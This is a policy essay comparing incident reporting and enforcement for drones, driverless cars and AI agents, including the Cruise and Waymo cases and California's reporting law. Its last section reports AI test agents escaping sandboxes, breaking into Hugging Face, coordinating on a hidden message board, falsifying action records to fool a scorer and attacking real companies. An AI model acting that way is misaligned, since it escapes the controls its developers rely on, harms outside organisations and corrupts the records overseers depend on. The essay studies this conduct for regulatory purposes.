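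The threshold for injuries is an injury that usually requires a night in hospital, or any loss of consciousness. The FAA included loss of consciousness because it suggests that a drone hit someone on the head, which the ban on flying over people was meant to prevent. The agency therefore chose this criterion both for the harm itself and because it could indicate a violation.

Most of the events that alarmed the FAA in 2015 would fall below this threshold. The White House crash apparently hurt nobody, and the child in Pasadena went home after treatment. Sightings near airports would not count, however close the drone came. The power line incident would probably qualify, but Part 107 did not apply to hobby flights. A $500 threshold for AI agents would likewise exclude Operator's $31 grocery bill, and perhaps the Replit deletion, since it is hard to put a price on data that the owner later recovered.

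The Air Line Pilots Association and others wanted the FAA to require reports of "fly-aways", when a drone stops responding and leaves. They argued that these reports would show how reliable the equipment was. The FAA refused, saying that required reports were meant to direct its inspectors to accidents that might involve violations. Pilots could voluntarily report other problems to an existing confidential system, and the agency does not use those reports against the people who file them.

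That reasoning looks weaker now that the FAA uses safety event data to write rules, refine policy and design safety outreach, as well as to investigate violations (*sUAS Part 107 Safety Event Reporting System*, 2026). The agency has kept the threshold it chose for a narrower purpose. Reports of serious accidents can help inspectors decide where to look, but they are little help in estimating how often a control link fails without hurting anyone.

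### Remote ID

A number painted on a drone can be read only from close up, as the FAA acknowledged when it designed a replacement, Remote ID. Congress had told the agency in 2016 to develop a way to identify drones and their operators from a distance. Remote ID is often compared to a digital licence plate, and Judge Pillard's opinion in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022) fully explains how it works.

The owner registers the drone's serial number with the FAA, along with a name and contact details. From takeoff to shutdown, the drone then broadcasts its serial number, its position and the position of its pilot's controls. Anyone in range can read the message with a phone app, and one estimate put the range at about a mile. If the signal fails during a flight, the pilot must land as soon as practicable. Older drones can comply with an add-on module, and drones that cannot broadcast may fly only in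 a few places.

| Type of drone | What it broadcasts | Where it may fly under the Remote ID rule |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in Remote ID | Serial number, position, altitude, speed, time, any emergency, and the position of the controls | No extra limit |
| Older drone with an added module | Mostly the same, but the takeoff point instead of the position of the controls, and no emergency status | Within the pilot's sight |
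| No Remote ID | Nothing | Within the pilot's sight, in areas the FAA has recognised for this purpose |

The remote identification message does not contain the owner's name. Only the FAA can match the serial number to its registration records, and it may pass the name to the police only when necessary and relevant to its own enforcement. A police officer near the drone can therefore see where the pilot is standing but cannot look up who owns the drone. The location is probably more useful than the name for stopping a dangerous flight, but anyone nearby can also see it, including a neighbour angry about the drone.

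Remote identification took about seven years to put in place. The 2016 statute called for standards within a year, and for rules or guidance a year after the FAA reported on those standards to Congress. The FAA published its proposal at the end of December 2019, received about 53,000 comments and issued the final rule in January 2021. Manufacturers had until 16 September 2022 to build the signal into new drones, and pilots had until 16 September 2023 to comply. Registration had taken two months, but it required only a website and a label.

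### Brennan v. Dickson

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owned a drone shop, asked the appeals court in Washington to annul the Remote ID rule. He accepted that identification was appropriate for real safety concerns, but argued that this rule would violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches because it allowed the government to track every pilot all the time without a warrant. He pointed out that even if a drone flew low in a fenced private garden, the signal would reveal its pilot's location at home.

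The court rejected the challenge in July 2022. Judge Pillard reasoned that people fly drones in the open, where they can hardly expect privacy, and that the rule exempts flights indoors or inside a netted enclosure. The rule also only required drones to carry the equipment, and did not authorise the police to monitor the signals.

The amount of data mattered too. In an earlier case the Supreme Court had objected to the government's use of 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. By contrast, the average recreational drone pilot made seven flights a month, for about 94 minutes in total, and the signal reached only people nearby. The FAA had also dropped its more intrusive 2019 proposal, under which private companies would have logged flights over the internet and stored the data for the agency. Under the final rule, the agency had no plans to keep the broadcasts.

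Brennan challenged the rule as a whole, so he had to show that it was unlawful in every application. The court left open whether a particular use might violate someone's rights, such as police collecting signals over long periods. The decision therefore supports identification that is local, brief and separate from the owner's name. A central log of everything a person's drone or AI agent had done would be harder to defend on the same reasoning.

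### Compliance and effect

Identification seems to have helped enforcement more than it prevented harm, though the evidence is thin. Owners had registered 865,505 drones by mid-2022, 538,172 of them for recreation. The FAA had expected people to buy 1.6 million drones for recreation in 2015 alone. The gap suggests that a large number of drones were never registered, but it doesn't give a compliance rate, because many drones are too light to need registration and others break or go unused.

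The FAA received about six reports of unauthorised flights a day in 2019, up from between three and four a day in the first eleven months of 2015, before registration began. There were more drones by 2019, so the risk from each one may have fallen, but these figures are not enough to tell. When it wrote the Remote ID rule, the FAA predicted that the rule would discourage unsafe flying. This is plausible for pilots who behave badly because they feel anonymous, but the prediction is not evidence that it did.

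Remote ID also does little about a pilot who switches the signal off or builds a drone without one. But if nearly everyone else complies, a drone with no signal stands out, and the police know to investigate it first. Identifiers carried by AI agents would also need high compliance to help in this way.

The wildfires are the strongest example of harm that Remote ID might have reduced. In June 2015, a drone kept firefighting aircraft on the ground for two and a half hours while its operator was somewhere nearby. Remote ID would not have kept the drone out of the closed airspace, but someone on the ground might have used the signal to find the operator in minutes, which could have made the interruption much shorter.

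Geofencing acts before a drone enters a restricted area. The software uses the drone's GPS position to warn the pilot or keep the drone out, so it can stop a careless pilot without anyone having to identify them. According to the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the manufacturer DJI had built altitude limits and GPS-based warnings and restrictions into its products by 2016. But the operating limits in Part 107 apply to pilots and do not require a geofence, so this protection depended on the manufacturer's willingness to keep it.

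## Driverless cars: crash reports, smaller fleets and suspended permits

In the United States, a federal agency oversees the safety of driverless cars, and the states decide who may operate them on their roads. The federal agency responded to early crashes by requiring crash reports. Arizona and California stopped or restricted individual companies, usually within days or weeks of the event that prompted the action.

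### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The employee was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

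Uber immediately stopped all its road tests. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's tests in the state. Until then, Arizona had required very little of Uber and had not required a permit for tests with a person behind the wheel. Uber had moved cars there in late 2016, after it refused to apply for a testing permit in California and that state revoked the cars' registrations as a result.

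Arizona quickly suspended Uber's testing and let other developers continue theirs. But the state had no milder measure in place that might have exposed the problem earlier, such as requiring Uber to report how it supervised its test drivers. The Safety Board later named the employee's inattention as the main cause and listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. Uber closed its Arizona programme that May and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

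### The Standing General Order

At the time, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had no dependable way to learn of such crashes. Manufacturers already sent it "early warning" reports, but only every quarter. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 account of its reporting rules, these reports did not identify cars with automated driving and covered a death only if someone had claimed that a defect was involved.

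NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) filled this gap on 29 June 2021. An existing statute already let the agency order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", so it did not need a new law. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in an attached list and serves with a copy. In 2026 there were 106 of them, including carmakers, suppliers of driving software and fleet operators. People who own or drive the cars have no duty to report.

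The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a person has to pay attention throughout. A crash on a public road is reportable only if the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before impact. This window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control to the driver just beforehand.

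A crash means physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The operator may have to report a crash even if its own car touched nothing, such as when a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a lamp post. The reporting deadline runs from when the company first hears of the crash, even if it hears through an unverified news story or customer complaint.

NHTSA has since changed the deadlines and thresholds twice, in 2023 and 2025.

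| Event | 2021 order | 2023 amendment | 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 1 day, if involved in any way | 1 day, if involved in any way | 5 days, if struck |
| Only a tow-away or an air bag deployment | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days, but tow-aways no longer count for Level 2 systems |
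| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with a partial $1,000 damage threshold |
| A month with nothing to report | Report saying so | Report saying so | No report |
| Maximum fine for a related series of violations | $115.0 million | $131.6 million | $139.4 million |

*NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explains that the 2023 amendment mostly addressed complaints from industry. The amendment also closed a loophole, so that NHTSA now treats the system as engaged if a driver tries to switch it on just before a crash and it does not turn on.

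NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) went further and exempted some crashes from reporting altogether. It set a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting, which does not apply if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. The exempted crashes are mainly those in which other people cause minor damage, such as when a driver rolls into a stationary robotaxi at a red light and leaves a $600 dent. If a robotaxi swerves into a fence to avoid a cyclist and does not hit them, the crash no longer triggers the five-day deadline, but the operator would still have to report it by the 15th of the following month.

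NHTSA gave two practical reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. The first was that companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. The second was that most companies contacted NHTSA directly after a notable crash. The first reason is persuasive, since a fast report is of little use if nobody acts on it for days. The second depends on companies being frank when they call, and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, showed in 2023 that they may not be. The agency also had a commercial aim. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, saying the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process".

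The reports are fairly cheap. NHTSA estimates that each takes two hours and that companies will spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on about 9,600 reports and updates, down from 31,319 hours under the previous version. At the agency's figure of $126.29 an hour, that is roughly $250 a report and $2.4 million a year for the whole industry. The estimate probably leaves out some of what worries companies most, such as bad publicity and lawsuits. Even so, most of the 14 comments NHTSA received in 2026 supported extending the order, and the agency kept the 2025 version unchanged.

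### What NHTSA publishes

NHTSA began releasing the crash data in June 2022, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA and Motor Vehicle Safety Update*. Anyone can download the files, which the agency updates monthly. They list the company, car model, month, road type, what the car hit and a description of events. NHTSA removes personal details and told companies from the start that it would not keep most of the rest confidential.

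Companies may ask the regulator to withhold the version of the driving system, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. The domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, times of day or kinds of weather. These are reasonable trade secrets to claim, but they are also what an outsider most needs to understand a crash. Without them, a reader may learn that a robotaxi hit a parked car in the rain but not whether the company had designed the system to work in rain.

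### Why the counts mislead

The order does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far the cars travel, so NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for fleet size or mileage. A company can report more crashes than its rival just because it drives many more miles.

Raw crash counts can make a small robotaxi fleet look safer than a large one even when its cars crash more often per mile. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, compared with about 203 for human drivers over the same distance. If a small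 rival drove one million miles and had four crashes, it would have one-sixteenth as many crashes as Waymo but about three times the crash rate.

An average crash rate can also mislead because results vary by city. The same study found a 76% lower crash rate in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis would want to know which of these cities it resembles.

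The counts also depend on how easily a company finds out about a crash. Robotaxi operators monitor their own cars and receive sensor data almost immediately. Level 2 systems are in millions of privately owned cars, and some manufacturers hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems and about 3,700 involving Level 2 systems, even though Level 2 cars are far more numerous. Part of the difference comes from the stricter rules for automated systems, and part must come from crashes that manufacturers never learn about. A fall in reports after June 2025 could also reflect the new thresholds rather than fewer crashes.

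The data is better suited to finding individual defects. The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2024) records that the data is meant to help NHTSA's defect investigators. They can use the reports to decide whether to examine a crash while the evidence still exists, or to notice that several cars with the same software have failed in the same way. Neither use requires a crash rate. If ten robotaxis of one make hit the same kind of roadside barrier, investigators have good reason to look at the software however many miles the fleet has driven. The order also lets NHTSA penalise a company that hides information, as it did with Cruise.

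### Cruise's smaller fleet

In August 2023 a California commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, on 17 August, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the passenger went to hospital. The next day the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

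The measure took one day and was a request rather than an order. Cruise had a strong reason to accept because the DMV could suspend its permits. Ayres and Braithwaite expected their enforcement pyramid to work in much the same way, with the threat of a severe sanction making a mild one effective.

Halving a fleet, however, only roughly halves the number of times its cars encounter a fire engine. Each remaining car is as likely as before to misjudge the encounter. The measure makes most sense as a temporary one, when a regulator does not yet know what is wrong and wants to limit the damage. Cruise was still operating its reduced fleet when it had its worst crash, six weeks after the cut.

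### The October crash and the missing facts

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

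Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later reported that staff had planned to play the full video to regulators without commentary, but poor internet connections interfered in some meetings and staff did not point out the dragging. The firm blamed bad judgment and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

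A regulator has little reason to care which version is right, because in both it left the meeting without learning the most important fact, that the car had dragged an injured person. The human driver largely caused the first collision, and even a careful driver might not have avoided it. The dragging was a separate failure of Cruise's software that could happen again with any car in the fleet.

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. It said the cars were unsafe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in other states too. Penalties and a recall followed over the next year.

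| Response | What triggered it |
|---|---|
| Suspension of California permits, October 2023 | The dragging, and the failure to disclose it |
| Recall of 950 cars to change the software, November 2023 | The dragging |
| $112,500 penalty from California's utilities commission, 2024 | The failure to disclose |
| $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA, September 2024 | Incomplete reports under the Standing General Order |
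| $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024 | A false report to NHTSA |
| General Motors ends its robotaxi business, December 2024 | Cost and competition, by the company's account |

All three fines were for what Cruise had reported or failed to report, not for the crash itself. This seems sensible, because a fine for the crash would have given companies another reason to hide the next one, and the recall corrected the software that caused the dragging. NHTSA's penalty was small compared with the legal maximum, then $131.6 million for a related series of violations, and trivial for General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits was far more damaging, and Cruise never resumed driverless service to the public.

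If Cruise had described everything on 3 October, the DMV might still have suspended the permits, since it also found the cars unsafe. But in August the DMV had accepted a smaller fleet after a crash that injured a passenger, and Cruise had a software fix for the dragging within about five weeks, so a short suspension followed by a gradual return was also plausible. The omission made that much less likely, because the DMV would have had to rely on Cruise's own account of whether the fix worked.

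The case is also relevant to NHTSA's later decision to relax its reporting deadlines. Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day report and its ten-day update, so NHTSA did not learn of it from either. More time might help an honest company establish what happened, but only an independent source, such as the car's full video, protects a regulator against an incomplete account. Lawmakers who set reporting deadlines for AI developers also face the risk of incomplete accounts.

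### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 several of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides across the country. It then recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company's federal recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

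The changes did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down. A video of the encounter spread widely.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV acted six days after the first of the November incidents, and the public learned of the decision six days later.

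The DMV's authority covers only California, but Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company offered freeway rides in five of the 13 areas where it operated (15 according to Potter). The cars in all five presumably ran the same software, so a fault that California considered dangerous would have been hard to defend in Arizona. California's restriction thus affected freeway service nationwide without any federal order.

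The Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company also continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo said that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, which makes them near misses. The Standing General Order applies only to crashes, so it would not have required a report of any of them. NHTSA can consider other events when it looks for defects, and Waymo's recall report shows that federal law can lead a company to disclose near misses once it recognises a defect. But a regulator that relied only on crash reports would not have learned of the problem on Route 101 until there was a crash, such as a car hitting a worker.

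Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV described recurring incursions. The DMV's description is more convincing. More than a dozen incursions before the recall, and three cars entering one closure after it, look like a single fault that the repair did not fix. Waymo might reply that its cars pass thousands of work zones safely, but only its own data could show that, and its reported defence relies on crash figures instead.

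The reason for escalation also differs from that in the enforcement pyramid. Cruise lost its permits partly because it had not been candid. Waymo paused its service and issued a recall in the spring, and nothing suggests that it withheld information. The DMV moved from corrective actions to a ban because the corrections had failed, so a cooperative company can avoid a tougher measure only if its repairs work.

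### Waymo's safety figures

Waymo has a strong general safety record. By its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The Insurance Institute's estimate of a 68% reduction covers fewer miles and apparently a broader class of crash, so it does not contradict Waymo's figures, and it provides outside support for the same general conclusion.

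Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned in Sataua's article that Waymo's software and cars change constantly. Earlier versions drove many of the 270 million miles. He also thinks robotaxis will have to become "magnitudes safer" than people to expand, because the public expects more of a machine than of a human driver.

Even if the DMV accepted all of Waymo's percentages, it could still close the freeways to the company's cars, because most of the miles behind those figures were probably on other roads. Waymo had carried freeway passengers for less than a year, with a break of about two months. A low overall crash rate is weak evidence of how its cars behave around construction workers at freeway speed. Such encounters are a small part of all driving, so a serious fault there might not noticeably change the average.

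### California's incremental powers

In 2023 the DMV's formal sanctions were mainly suspension and revocation, so it had to ask Cruise to shrink its fleet. Newer rules let it restrict a permit without suspending it, by limiting the number of cars a company runs, the area or roads they use, their speed, or the weather in which they operate. The DMV imposed this kind of restriction on Waymo when it modified the company's permit to ban freeway driving.

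These limits suit different faults. A rain restriction makes sense if water interferes with a car's sensors, and a lower speed limit reduces the harm from crashes whose cause is still unknown. A limit on area can keep cars away from one difficult junction or, as with Waymo, from a whole class of road. Limiting fleet size is the least precise of the four, because it reduces the number of failures without making any trip safer.

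A precise restriction requires a correct diagnosis of the fault. The DMV's freeway ban does not stop a Waymo car from entering a construction zone on a city street. The ban is still reasonable, because cars on city streets travel more slowly and are less likely to kill a worker. But if the underlying fault were a general failure to recognise closures, the ban would have removed only its most dangerous consequences.

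Partial restrictions also let a company keep gathering evidence about safety. Waymo can improve its software on freeways with a person ready to take over, and its city cars still encounter cones, barriers and emergency vehicles every day. Cruise lost its driverless service and its driverless tests at the same time, which made it much harder to show that its cars had become safe. To lift the freeway ban, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no deadline and published no test, so Waymo and its passengers cannot tell how much evidence will be enough.

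### A permit, an operator and an operating domain

California could act quickly because it already required a permit for driverless operation. The DMV withdrew or narrowed that permission, and the company then had to prove that it deserved to have it restored. The DMV did not have to win a lawsuit, as eBay did, or write a new rule, as the FAA did for drones. Arizona also imposed a suspension quickly, under much looser rules, but it had no permit conditions to tighten before anyone died.

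The measures also depended on having one company to address. Waymo runs its fleet, monitors it and can change its software, so an order to Waymo reaches every car. By contrast, private owners drive cars with Level 2 systems, and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. Finally, Waymo's service had a defined operating domain. Freeway driving was a distinct part of it that the DMV could describe in a sentence and Waymo could switch off within days.

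AI agents mostly lack these features. American developers do not need a permit to release an agent, so a regulator has nothing to suspend unless a legislature creates a permit requirement. Responsibility is often split among several parties, so there may be no single operator for the regulator to address. An agent that runs on its developer's servers is fairly similar to a robotaxi, because the developer can see what it did and change it for everyone. An agent that customers run on their own computers with a downloaded model is more like a privately owned car with driver assistance, except that the developer may be unable to recall it.

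The operating domain may be the hardest to reproduce, because a general-purpose agent can book travel in the morning and edit a company's payroll in the afternoon, often with the same browser. Restrictions on an agent's capabilities need some equivalent of the freeway, a part of its work with boundaries clear enough for a developer to close it off and a regulator to check. Access to payment systems or live databases might qualify, but a ban on "risky tasks" would be too vague for anyone to say in advance which tasks it covered.

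## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the state reporting laws

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents left the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois had already passed laws requiring the developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". California officials later said the breach fell below the threshold in their law, although OpenAI had called it an unprecedented cyber incident.

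### The intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its products and relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks got around the network limits, shared what they had learned on an improvised message board, and began looking for help on outside services.

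OpenAI was using the agents internally and had not released them to customers. Most ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, but the agents running it were part of the same tests and also had reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face dated the attack to 9–13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, told law enforcement, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems led its staff to files the agents had left behind, which contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20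 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and its published software was clean. OpenAI's technical report later added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public part of Hugging Face's site. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, with credentials that the owners had left exposed online. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

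On 26 August OpenAI published its full account, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page study of the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they counted 1,200 agents that had used the message board and 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers by cheating and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

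OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After an outage on 4 July, the security team blocked the routes the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again a day later.

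### The other disclosures of 2026

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. An Anthropic policy manager described the result on 10 August at a California hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She said the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Claude models had used very basic techniques to enter the systems of real organisations, apparently treating those systems as part of the exercise. She said that no customer data was affected and that Anthropic had notified the organisations.

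By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). Google confirmed similar intrusions (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

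OpenAI had two further incidents. On 20 July, the day before it accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, it disclosed that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The other incident became public when Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

In nearly all these cases, the public depended on a developer choosing to investigate and disclose what it found. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is a minimum, since METR can count only what it observes or what others disclose. If a developer has disclosed nothing, its agents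 may have behaved well, or it may not have searched its logs.

### What the three state laws require

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked within days of OpenAI's announcement whether any state law had required it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a critical safety incident by the same four categories.

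| Category | Did the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage | No, the harm was far smaller |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
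| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The fourth category is the only one that does not require actual harm. The California Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omitted it, describing the reporting duty as covering only death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

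SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

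The report can be very short. Under the text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, it includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one. However, the office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

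The question about internal use shows that SB 53 already covers unreleased models. Large developers must also send the office periodic summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. The obstacle to applying the law to OpenAI's agents was therefore its definition of an incident, not the fact that the agents were internal.

### Applying the fourth category

The first element is that the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet this element, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide their actions.

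The August findings make deception easier to argue. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the METR and Redwood study in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents falsified some records of their own actions so that the scorer would accept their answers. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but the law's wording does not require a human victim, and a developer relies on those records to see what its agents have done. However, a scorer that marks answers is arguably neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The agents did defeat a control when they escaped the sandbox, but an escape does not necessarily involve deception.

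The second element excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking against assigned targets in a controlled setting and, as far as they knew, not deception or an attack on a real company.

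The narrower reading fits the text better. The exclusion is probably meant for cases like another test KQED describes, in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a closed system and report back. If the model does so, the researcher has learned what the test was meant to measure, and a report to the state would add little. Mythos then went further and reached the wider internet, which is harder to excuse from reporting on that basis. Under KQED's reading, a developer could avoid the fourth category for almost anything an unreleased model did during testing.

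Arnold and Llerena consider the third element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Better hacking ability makes an agent's mistakes more dangerous, but most improvements in a model do that to some extent.

OpenAI's later account supports the opposite view. In it, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It would be awkward for a company to publish that and also tell a regulator that the incident showed no material increase in risk. Yet OpenAI also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. This suggests that much of the danger came from the test conditions, though developers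 will presumably keep testing models in similar conditions.

The breach arguably meets each element, but a developer has to report an incident only if it meets all three, and OpenAI had good grounds to doubt that this one did. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks before the main evidence on deception came out. Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law is that officials need the information in a report to judge whether an incident was deceptive or showed greater risk, yet the answer determines whether the law requires a report.

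On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the Assembly hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. These statements are the closest thing to official guidance so far, but neither Snow nor the spokesperson explained which element was missing.

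The Anthropic cases are easier to decide, because if the models concealed nothing, they don't meet the law's deception requirement, even though they entered real organisations' systems. The law can therefore exempt an agent that openly breaks into a company while covering one that deceives its developer but causes no outside harm. The focus on deception has some logic, because deception makes every other safeguard less reliable, but it makes less sense for deception to be the only ground for a report when nobody has been hurt.

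### Reporting before harm

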